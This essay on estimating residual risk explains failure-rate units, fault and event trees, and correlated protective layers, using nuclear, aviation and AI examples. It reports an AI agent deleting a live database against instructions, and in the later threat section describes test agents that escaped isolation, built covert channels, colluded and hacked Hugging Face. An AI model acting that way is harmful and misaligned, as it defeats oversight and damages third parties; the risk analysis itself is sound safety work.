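# Estimating residual risk across many threats, and deciding what failure rates are acceptable

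## What residual risk means and how failure rates are stated

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. The term applies across risk management, including to reactors with emergency shutdown systems, airliners with duplicate flight computers and, more recently, AI systems whose developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and add filters and monitoring. No set of measures stops everything, so whoever builds or licenses the system has to estimate the remaining risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is tolerable. People often try to do both with a single percentage without defining what it measures.

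*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a common reference for AI, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment". Its publisher, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's measurement and standards body. NIST took the definition from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management. "Treatment" covers whatever people do to avoid, reduce or contain a risk. NIST uses "risk" to mean a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The wording may change because a revision is in progress, according to a notice above *Framing Risk* (2023), the web version of the relevant chapter.

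*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a playground to explain residual risk, the risk that remains after precautions. A threat is anything that could start a sequence leading to harm, such as a child losing its grip on a climbing frame. A layer is a protective measure that can stop the threat by itself when it works, such as a railing or a parent standing underneath. Soft ground doesn't stop the fall, but it reduces severity, meaning how bad the harm is, so the child gets a bruise where it might have broken an arm. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for things to go wrong, which here depends on how many children climb and how often. The residual risk is the chance of falls that get past both the railing and the parent, together with how bad the resulting harm would be. Van Lier and colleagues point out that this is a potential for harm, which exists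 before anyone has fallen.

An AI example is a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other programs, with access to a company's database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recall that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The threat is an unwanted delete command, which may come from a misread task or from an attacker who hid an instruction in a document the agent processes. A permission check outside the agent is one layer, and an employee who must confirm each deletion is another. A backup reduces the harm if a deletion gets past both. Exposure is the number of tasks the agent performs or, better, the number of commands it sends.

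Severity should be measured separately from frequency. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations. Rabanser and colleagues use the same product and weight a violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. If one agent commits low-severity violations in 4 percent of its tasks and another commits high-severity violations in 1 percent, both score 0.01, though few people would call them equally safe. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent. Their severity scale still seems too narrow for catastrophes, since the worst possible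 outcome counts only four times as much as a minor violation.

### The unit of a failure rate

"99 percent reliable" is meaningless without a unit. The table assumes that the system runs all year and that its operators restart it after each failure.

| "99 percent reliable" per | Expected failures in a year |
| --- | --- |
| demand, with 1 demand a year | 0.01 |
| demand, with 1,000 demands a year | 10 |
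| hour | about 88 |
| year | about 0.01 |
| 30-year system lifetime | about 0.0003 |

Between the hourly and the lifetime reading lies a factor of more than 250,000.

The right measure of failure depends on what the system does. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use a rate of failures over time for a computer that continuously controls a dangerous process. An emergency shutdown system sits idle until something else goes wrong, so they use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. For a telephone exchange, availability, the share of time it works, may matter most. The choice takes judgement for flight-control computers, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing and a rate per flight may therefore describe them better than a rate per hour.

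Protective layers around an AI system mostly resemble the shutdown system. They face attempts, so the basic figure is the miss rate, the share of threats reaching a layer that it fails to stop. Take a miss rate of 1 percent and one serious attempt a year. The chance of a breach in any year is 1 percent, and breaches come once a century on average. Now let 1,000 serious attempts arrive each year. The expected number of breaches is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a year, and the chance of at least one is

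1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996,

which is as good as certain. The layer is exactly as good as before. To get back to a 1 percent chance of a breach per year, its owner would need a miss rate of about 1 in 100,000, or 99.999 percent reliability per attempt. (The sum assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that none affects the next, which is generous when the attempts come from people who learn.)

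The same conversion can make a requirement that looks extreme seem ordinary. A frequently quoted target for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. That implies about 100 million flying hours in total, or roughly nine hours per aircraft per day. They do not think a one-in-ten chance is an unreasonable requirement for one of the many systems on an aircraft.

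These conversions require a record of exposure. Pan and colleagues re-analysed 479 "disengagements", when a self-driving car left autonomous mode, from four companies testing on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by raw count than by events per mile. For AI agents, the counterpart of mileage would be task-hours or tool calls, but published incident reports rarely include either. Pan and colleagues therefore use such reports to classify causes and do not compute rates from them.

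A failure rate also needs a definition of failure and a set of conditions. NIST adopts a standard definition of reliability as performing as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit about which ones it covers. For the database agent, someone must decide whether a deletion counts as a failure if the backup reverses it within a minute, and whether the failure rate still holds after the developer replaces the underlying model. Pan and colleagues would retest after such a change, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

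### Frequency, confidence and test score

Even when the unit is settled, "99 percent" can refer to different quantities. It can be a frequency, as in all the examples so far, meaning that 99 of every 100 attempts fail. It can be a degree of confidence, meaning how sure we can be, given the evidence, that a claimed frequency is true. Or it can be a score, the share of items on a particular test that the system got right.

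Benchmark scores are the easiest figures to get and the most often misread. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark (a standard test) from accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained. The second is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions the test's makers happened to pick. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence for a difference on the wider set of questions is inconclusive. Even that wider set consists of test questions rather than what users or attackers will send to a deployed system, and NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation.

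A score also doesn't show the pattern of failure. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the same work, compares two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83 percent. One set contains word problems about small data tables, and the other contains arguments to judge as valid or invalid. The models were more consistent on the table problems when given the same question again, and more of the variation was between questions.

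In an exaggerated example, a steady system always passes the same 83 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 17, while an erratic system has an 83 percent chance of passing each task on any run. Their average scores are the same. But if every task is run five times, the steady system passes 83 tasks on all five runs, while the erratic one passes only about 39 on all five.

Neither a failure rate nor the confidence in it is informative alone, because the same evidence supports different rates at different confidence levels. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a protection system that survives 4,602 test demands without a failure. If the test cases represent real use and the testers notice every failure, assessors can claim with 99 percent confidence that the system's probability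 of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, the run also supports a claim of about 1 in 1,500 with 95 percent confidence, or 1 in 2,000 with 90 percent.

So "99 percent reliable with 95 percent confidence" contains two numbers about two different things. The 99 percent is about attempts: at most 1 in 100 gets through. The 95 percent is about the claim itself, and it leaves a 1 in 20 chance that the true miss rate is worse than 1 percent. How much worse, the phrase leaves open. Bishop and colleagues work out the most pessimistic reading. If the claim is true, let the miss rate be exactly 1 percent; if it is false, let the layer miss everything. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then

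0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595,

or about 6 percent. That is an extreme case and few real layers would be so bad. Still, five of those six percentage points come from doubt about the claim, and a better layer would do little to remove them without better evidence.

British regulators ran into this difference in the early 1990s while licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The original requirement for its software-based protection system was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 10,000. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for the simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted it. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody could say clearly how confident the assessors were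 in either number, or how confident the regulator needed to be.

### Chance, ignorance and attack

The two numbers reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the world. Even if the miss rate is known to be exactly 1 percent, nobody can predict which attempt will get through. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, in this case about the miss rate itself. Bishop and colleagues treat software failure as partly a matter of chance because users do not know beforehand which circumstances will make a program fail or when they will arise, even though the program will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur.

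The distinction between chance and ignorance matters when there are many attempts. If a layer is known to miss 1 percent of attempts, its owner should expect about 10 breaches in 1,000 attempts, give or take about three. If the miss rate is instead equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, the average is still 1 percent, and a single attempt carries the same risk. Over 1,000 attempts, however, the owner should expect either about 1 breach or about 19, and a result near 10 would be surprising. Chance variation tends to even out over many attempts, but uncertainty about the rate does not, because the same unknown rate applies to every attempt. More testing can reduce this uncertainty but not the chance variation.

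Failure rates are harder to predict when someone may deliberately attack the system. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its failure rate in another, yet an attacker chooses the environment. Rabanser and colleagues measure natural variation and incidental faults but exclude attacks, so a good result on their metrics would be weak evidence about an agent under attack. Protecting a system against attack can also conflict with protecting it against accidents. In military systems, according to Littlewood and Strigini, safety from the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, while safety from the system's own faults would favour simple, conservative designs.

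The operator of a real system faces many threats at once, some accidental and some hostile, and relies on several layers of defence whose miss rates are known only roughly. The operator must estimate how likely at least one serious failure is over a stated period, and decide what likelihood is acceptable. Arithmetic and evidence inform the estimate, but the acceptable likelihood is a matter of risk tolerance, which NIST describes as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST's framework does not prescribe a level of tolerance. Van Lier and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, but does not fully settle what principles they should use.

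## Adding up the risk from many threats

An operator who faces many threats can estimate the total risk by listing the threats, tracing how each one leads to the harm, and estimating how often it arises (its frequency) and the chance that it gets past every layer once it has arisen (its conditional probability). Multiplying the two gives the expected number of harmful events from that threat, and adding the products gives the total. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. The sum only makes sense for threats that lead to the same harm, or at least to harms of similar severity, so an operator worried about both deleted and stolen records needs two totals.

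### Event trees and fault trees

Suppose the database agent sends 20 unwanted delete commands a year (all figures here are invented). The permission check misses 1 in 10 of these commands, the employee who must confirm deletions wrongly approves 1 in 20, and the backup fails to restore the data 1 time in 50.

An event tree follows a threat forward in time. The analyst writes the unwanted command on the left of the page and draws a fork for each layer. At the permission check, 18 of the year's 20 commands go down the branch marked "stopped" and 2 go on to the employee. The employee lets through 0.1 a year, and the backup repairs nearly all of the damage. The branch on which everything fails carries

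20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.002

permanent losses a year, or one every 500 years.

A fault tree runs backward from the harm, which engineers call the top event, to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. The probabilities here are per unwanted command:

- Permanent loss of data requires all of these (AND):
  - The permission check fails, because of either (OR)
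    - wrongly set rules (0.09), or
    - an administrator's password in the agent's possession (0.01).
  - The employee approves the deletion (0.05).
  - The backup fails, because of either (OR)
    - a backup job that stopped unnoticed (0.01), or
    - the same administrator's password, which lets the agent delete the backup too (0.01).

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic failures that causes the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two. The first is the password and the employee's mistake, with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The second, without the password, is wrong rules, the employee's mistake and a stopped backup job, with probability 0.09 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000045. Adding these and multiplying by 20 commands a year gives about 0.011 losses a year, or roughly one every 90 years.

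Each layer has the same average miss rate as in the event tree, but the risk is more than five times as high because the password defeats two layers at once. The event tree left this out because it multiplied the average miss rates. It would have given the right answer if its last fork had used the backup's miss rate in cases where the permission check has already failed, which is about 11 percent rather than 2 percent. The operator can also use the cut sets to decide what to fix. Keeping the password away from the agent would remove about nine-tenths of the risk, while a perfect backup job would remove less than a tenth.

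### The Reactor Safety Study and its review

Experts had tried to estimate the probability of a reactor accident since early in the Cold War, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, but in practice reactor safety rested on cautious design rules and qualitative judgement. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study to inform Congress about the law on liability for nuclear accidents. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale application of fault trees and event trees. The analysts studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100.

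After a congressman complained about the study's executive summary, the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) judged the tree method sound and recommended using it more widely. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that it greatly understated the uncertainty. They thought its uncertainty factor of five was too small, but could not supply a better number. Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when the interviewer on *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, suggested that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

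One of the reviewers' examples concerns three neighbouring control rods, which shut down a nuclear reactor when they slide into its core. On the study's figures, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion if rods fail independently, and one in a million if one rod failure in a hundred makes all the rods fail. To get a single number, the analysts multiplied the two chances and took the square root, which gives one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind".

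The NRC accepted the criticism. In the policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the commission said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. Its 1975 press release had put a nearby resident's chance of fatal injury in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. The commission still wanted more use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation, and it allowed its staff to use the study's estimates to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, defended the study's numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* said that they were probably pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than 4.

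Comparisons and totals use the same doubtful probabilities, but some errors cancel in a comparison, which supports the NRC's position. If every probability is too low by a factor of ten, so is the total, but the ranking is still right.

### The chance of at least one failure

Frequencies add up to an expected number of failures. For the chance of at least one, the earlier calculation for 1,000 equal attempts on one layer extends to threats with different probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability that threat number i gets through during some period, say a year. The probability that it does not is 1 − pᵢ. If the threats are independent, the probability that none of them gets through is the product of these terms, and so

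P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose that 100 threats each arise once a year and that the defences stop each with 99 percent reliability. The chance of at least one failure in the year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

With 95 percent reliability it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994, or 99.4 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption, but two bounds hold without it. The chance of at least one failure is at least the largest pᵢ, because that threat alone contributes that much. It is at most the sum of all the pᵢ, because the sum counts a year with two failures twice. For 100 threats at 99 percent reliability, the bounds are 1 percent and 100 percent. At 95 percent reliability they are 5 percent and 100 percent, since the sum is 5 and no probability exceeds 1. These ranges are too wide to be of much use for such a list.

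At one extreme, all 100 threats get through in the same years, perhaps because one monitoring system stops them all and it is down 1 percent of the time. Then 99 years in 100 have no failures and the other has 100. At the other extreme, no two threats ever get through in the same year, and every year has exactly one failure. The expected number of failures is one a year in both cases, because expected numbers add up whether or not the threats are independent. An operator who fears a single irreversible catastrophe would much prefer the first case. If each failure costs a fixed amount, the two are equally bad on average.

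So a weakness that many threats share usually pulls the chance of at least one failure below the 63 percent, at the price of worse years when it comes. (Among layers that guard against the same threat, a shared weakness does the opposite and raises the risk.)

An operator can also work backward from an acceptable total risk to a limit for each threat. If the total is 1 percent a year across 100 equal threats, each threat's annual risk can be at most 0.01 / 100, or 1 in 10,000, which requires 99.99 percent reliability against each. These limits keep the total within 1 percent even if the threats are dependent, because they rely only on the upper bound. Assuming independence would relax each limit only to about 1 in 9,950. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target comes from a similar division by 100. The shares need not be equal, and it may cost less to allow a larger share for a threat that is hard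 to stop and reduce the others.

### Why a few threats usually dominate

Real threats are rarely equal. Here is a list of 100 with made-up but more realistic probabilities:

| Number of threats | Chance that each gets through in a year | Contribution to the sum | Share of the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 46% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 37% |
| 15 | 0.2% | 3% | 14% |
| 80 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 4% |

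If the threats are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 20 percent, and the top five account for 17 percent. Halving the largest threat lowers the total to just under 16 percent, while eliminating the 80 smallest lowers it only to a little over 19 percent. When a few threats dominate, dependence among the rest hardly matters, and the bounds are much tighter than for equal threats, at 10 percent and 21.8 percent.

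The Reactor Safety Study had a similar result. Its analysts picked out a relatively small number of important accident sequences from what Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study, call an impossibly large number. Small coolant leaks, disturbances of normal operation and human error were important contributors to the risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. They saw no reason to doubt that the discarded sequences added little risk in total, but they had not checked this independently.

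That check matters because the small entries are estimates and could be far too low. If one of the 80 actually has a 10 percent chance of getting through, the total in the example rises from 20 to 28 percent. Rough figures are enough for the bottom of the list, as long as the analyst knows that none of them is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

We can try this for AI with at least one careful list of threats. RAND, a US policy research organisation, examined how attackers might steal an advanced AI model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities (RAND, 2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories, from password cracking to bribery and military takeover.

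If an attacker tries each of the 38 vectors once and the defences stop each attempt with 99 percent reliability, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32 percent, assuming the outcomes are independent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 1 to 38 percent. At 95 percent reliability, it is about 86 percent with independence and between 5 and 100 percent without it. To keep the total at 1 percent, each vector could have a miss rate of only about 1 in 3,800.

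The equal probabilities are a simplifying assumption, and RAND's assessment contradicts them. The experts scored the feasibility of each vector from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. Eight of the vectors got the lowest score for all three weaker classes but a higher score for at least one of the two strongest. Leaving out those eight for a weaker attacker reduces the 32 percent to 26 percent. The scores cannot replace the assumed miss rates, because they describe attacks on an average technology company with only basic security.

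The formula also puts all 38 attacks under one OR gate, as though any of them were enough to steal the weights. RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if other attacks have to complete the theft. Many of the 38 are therefore basic failures in a fault tree, not complete routes. Bribing the right person might be enough, but a cracked password often would not be, so it belongs under an AND gate with whatever else the thief needs. On the assumptions above, 32 percent is better read as the chance that the attacker gains some useful foothold.

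### Overlaps and bad divisions

The length of a list of threats depends partly on how finely its makers divide them. If RAND's researchers had split every vector in two, and an analyst had still given each entry a miss rate of 1 percent, the total would have risen from 32 to 53 percent even though the actual risk was the same. An analyst who splits a threat therefore also has to divide its probability among the parts.

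Overlapping entries cause double counting. An unpatched flaw in the software that checks logins could go under two of RAND's headings, unauthorised code and weaknesses in access control. Broader catalogues have this problem too. Jackson and colleagues point out that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of AI risks from the literature, includes many overlapping entries.

Lumping threats together leads to the opposite error. RAND has a single entry for attacks through services and equipment that the organisation uses, and a large company may have hundreds of suppliers. If each supplier offers an attacker a 1 percent chance of success, then 1 percent for the whole entry is far too low. Minimal cut sets help with both errors because each combination of basic failures counts as one threat, whether it appears under two entries or shares an entry with other combinations.

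### Threats that nobody listed

A missing threat is harder to deal with because omitting it from the sum implicitly assigns it a probability of zero. Lewis and colleagues considered it "conceptually impossible" for event trees and fault trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They saw the practical aim as showing with reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. RAND's researchers call their own list "not exhaustive" and assume that security experts still don't know about some attack vectors.

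Reasonable assurance is harder to get with AI. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that the classical method assumes people can broadly name in advance the ways a system may fail, which suits a reactor better than a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment. They describe one attempt to address this, in which assessors go systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact instead of starting from well-known scenarios. This probably catches some threats that those scenarios would miss, but nobody can say how many remain.

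The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a recent example. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in July 2026. Agents that should have worked in isolation turned an internal software service into a message board and reached the internet through it. They found publicly exposed login credentials, then exploited previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through illicit channels, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack.

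RAND's published list of threats, which concerns theft of weights, includes most parts of this route: exposed credentials, previously unknown flaws and the expansion of illegitimate access. It does not include the route itself, in which a developer's own test agents pool their discoveries and attack another company. Catalogues of catastrophic AI risk already covered it under the very broad category of loss of control. Another list may have included the specific route, but OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, writes that she had been very wrong going in about five aspects of it, including its scale and the agents' goals.

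The gap was therefore at the level of detail where an analyst could have estimated a useful probability. "Loss of control" is too vague for that, and separate estimates for each technique would have missed the danger of combining them. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can assemble attack paths that may not be apparent to people who assess each weakness separately.

Still, there were earlier signs of this route. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Lewis and colleagues had asked the nuclear industry's regulator to analyze accident precursors as soon as they appeared,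 in the same way as known accident sequences. A threat list kept that way could have included test agents communicating with each other by June.

### Allowances for the unknown

Some analysts add an allowance for unlisted threats, either as a percentage of the total or as an extra entry called "other". Its size is hard to justify. Some of the 1978 reviewers guessed that unidentified accident sequences might add anything from a small increment to a small multiple of the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, but not a factor of ten. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could support so much confidence for a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

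The guess had some evidence behind it. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk. Several hundred reactor-years of operation had also produced no recognised precursor of a major accident that the study had left out, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. But several hundred reactor-years are weak evidence about accidents that may happen once in many thousands, and developers of new AI systems have much less experience to draw on.

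A percentage allowance also shrinks when the listed risk falls, even if the operator has learned nothing about the unlisted threats and done nothing to stop them. Suppose the listed threats add up to 1 percent and the operator adds a fifth of that, 0.2 percent, for the unlisted ones. If better defences then cut the listed risk to 0.1 percent, the allowance falls to 0.02 percent. A fixed allowance would stay at 0.2 percent and make up two-thirds of the new total, which seems closer to the truth.

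Arbitrary additions can also be larger than the figures they adjust. The Reactor Safety Study sorted releases of radioactivity into categories by size, then added 10 percent of the neighbouring categories' probabilities to each category's own. For the least likely categories, this addition was by far the largest part of the estimate. Lewis and colleagues called the procedure "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong", even though it made the risk look higher.

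A record of past incidents that the list missed would be a better basis. If 3 of an operator's last 20 incidents followed routes missing from its list at the time, unlisted threats caused 15 percent of them. The operator would need dated copies of the list and enough incidents to count, and the future would have to resemble the past. Even then, the count would be too low for skilled attackers, since most of their campaigns go on for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND.

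Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts state the limits of their knowledge and not be pressed to put numbers, other than bounds, on what nobody can quantify. An operator can do this by reporting the sum as the risk from listed threats only and putting any allowance for unlisted threats on a separate line, with the reason for its size. If the first line is 0.1 percent and the second is a guess of 0.2 percent, readers can see that further work on the listed threats cannot bring the total below 0.2 percent.

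## Combining layers of protection that may fail together

If three layers each miss 10 percent of threats and fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of threats get past all three. This multiplication is the main argument for defence in depth, the practice of placing several layers of protection against the same threat. It makes very high reliability look easy to achieve. A layer that stops 90 percent of threats is often easy to build, and nine of them would let through only one threat in a billion if they failed independently.

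As the database agent's password showed, the sum goes wrong when it uses each layer's average miss rate. Suppose an AI developer puts a filter on users' requests, a monitor on the model's answers and a human reviewer behind both. The chance that a harmful request gets past all of them is always

P(filter misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the filter missed) × P(reviewer misses, given that both missed).

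The monitor only matters for harmful requests that the filter lets through, and these are probably the better disguised ones. If the filter misses 10 percent of harmful requests, the monitor misses 40 percent of those, and the reviewer misses half of what remains, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 percent. Each layer may still miss only 10 percent of all harmful requests, but the joint miss rate is 20 times the 0.1 percent we would get by multiplying those three rates.

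### The correlation between two layers

For two layers, a single number can describe the dependence. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates and ρ the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same threat is exactly

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two layers miss threats with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss a threat is p₁p₂. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is then 0. It is 1 if the layers miss exactly the same threats, and negative if a miss by one makes a miss by the other less likely. Two layers that each miss 10 percent of threats, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent, compared with 1 percent if they were independent.

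| Correlation | Two layers that each miss 10% | Two layers that each miss 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the failures of two layers nearly doubles their joint miss rate, compared with independence, when each layer misses 10 percent of threats. When each misses 1 percent, the same correlation multiplies the joint miss rate by 11. Assuming independence can therefore be more misleading when the layers are better.

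Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to safeguards around language models and warn against comparing correlations across pairs of layers that have different miss rates. The correlation can reach 1 only if both layers miss equally often. If a filter misses 10 percent of threats and a monitor misses 1 percent, the correlation can be at most about 0.3. That value looks moderate, but it is the worst case, because the filter then misses everything that the monitor misses.

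The rate at which all layers miss a threat cannot exceed the best layer's miss rate, however many layers there are and however their failures are correlated. This bound leaves out any protection the other layers add.

### A shared cause sets a floor

Engineers often describe this dependence in terms of common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a power cut, defeats several layers at once. The beta factor is the share of a layer's failures that come from such events. Suppose two layers each miss 1 percent of threats and beta is 10 percent. The shared cause accounts for a tenth of each layer's misses, so it lets 0.1 percent of threats past both layers. Each layer also misses 0.9 percent of threats independently, which lets another 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008 percent, past both. The total is about 0.11 percent, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the shared cause. If the layers were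 fully independent, the total would be 0.01 percent.

A third layer of the same kind would hardly help. If the layers were independent, it would cut the joint miss rate by a factor of 100. Here it would nearly eliminate the 0.008 percent from independent failures but leave the 0.1 percent from shared failures unchanged.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposal for controlling high-risk AI systems, proves a general version. Let γ be the greatest probability that a shared cause is at work, and suppose that the layers otherwise fail independently. The joint miss rate is then at most

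γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the layers' miss rates).

For layers that each miss 10 percent of threats when no shared cause is at work, and a γ of 0.1 percent, the bound falls as follows:

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Bound with a shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |

Under these assumptions, a developer cannot demonstrate a joint miss rate below 0.05 percent, no matter how many layers they use. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the shared cause defeats every layer. A layer that the shared cause could not defeat, such as an offline backup that the agent's stolen password cannot open, would bring the rate below the bound.

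Using a single beta is also a simplification, which suits duplicate equipment better than layers of different kinds. In the database example, the password accounted for a tenth of the permission check's failures but half of the backup's.

Eslamimehr writes that layers of AI safeguards fail together because they share training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure, and recommends buying from different vendors, among other remedies. That may not be enough, because two vendors may have trained their models on much the same public data, and two separate organisations may license the same model, as Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. They would still look independent on an organisation chart. Ghanem also suspects that human reviewers become less independent if they see the machine's verdict before forming their own, which would apply to an employee who confirms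 an agent's deletions. The evidence for this is indirect so far, and Ghanem presents the idea as a hypothesis to test.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so a mistake in one version does no harm as long as most versions get that input right. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, called it a "fundamental conjecture" that versions written independently would be unlikely to contain similar errors.

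Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of a program, each written by a different graduate or senior undergraduate student at one of two universities. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, with different inputs for each version so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs, drawn at random to resemble real use.

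Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, the average one failed on 700 inputs in a million, and the worst failed on about 9,000. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with the roughly 127 times expected if failures had been independent, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment.

Voting still reduced the failure rate substantially. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a majority vote of three versions failed on an average of 40 inputs in a million, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been at most 1.5 per million, because two of the three have to fail together and a single version's failure rate was about 0.0007 (3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015). The multiplication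 rule would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 20.

The two researchers wrote their reply after nearly five years of criticism, most of it from Avizienis and his former students. The critics said that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow real diversity. They also cited their own experiment, in which six programs had few identical faults, and said that programs can fail independently if the developers follow best practice.

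Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiment had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can also make programs fail together. Many of the faults that caused joint failures in Knight and Leveson's own programs looked unrelated, and some were in unrelated parts of the code. They added that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. UCLA's 64-page specification had also prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left its programmers less room to write different programs.

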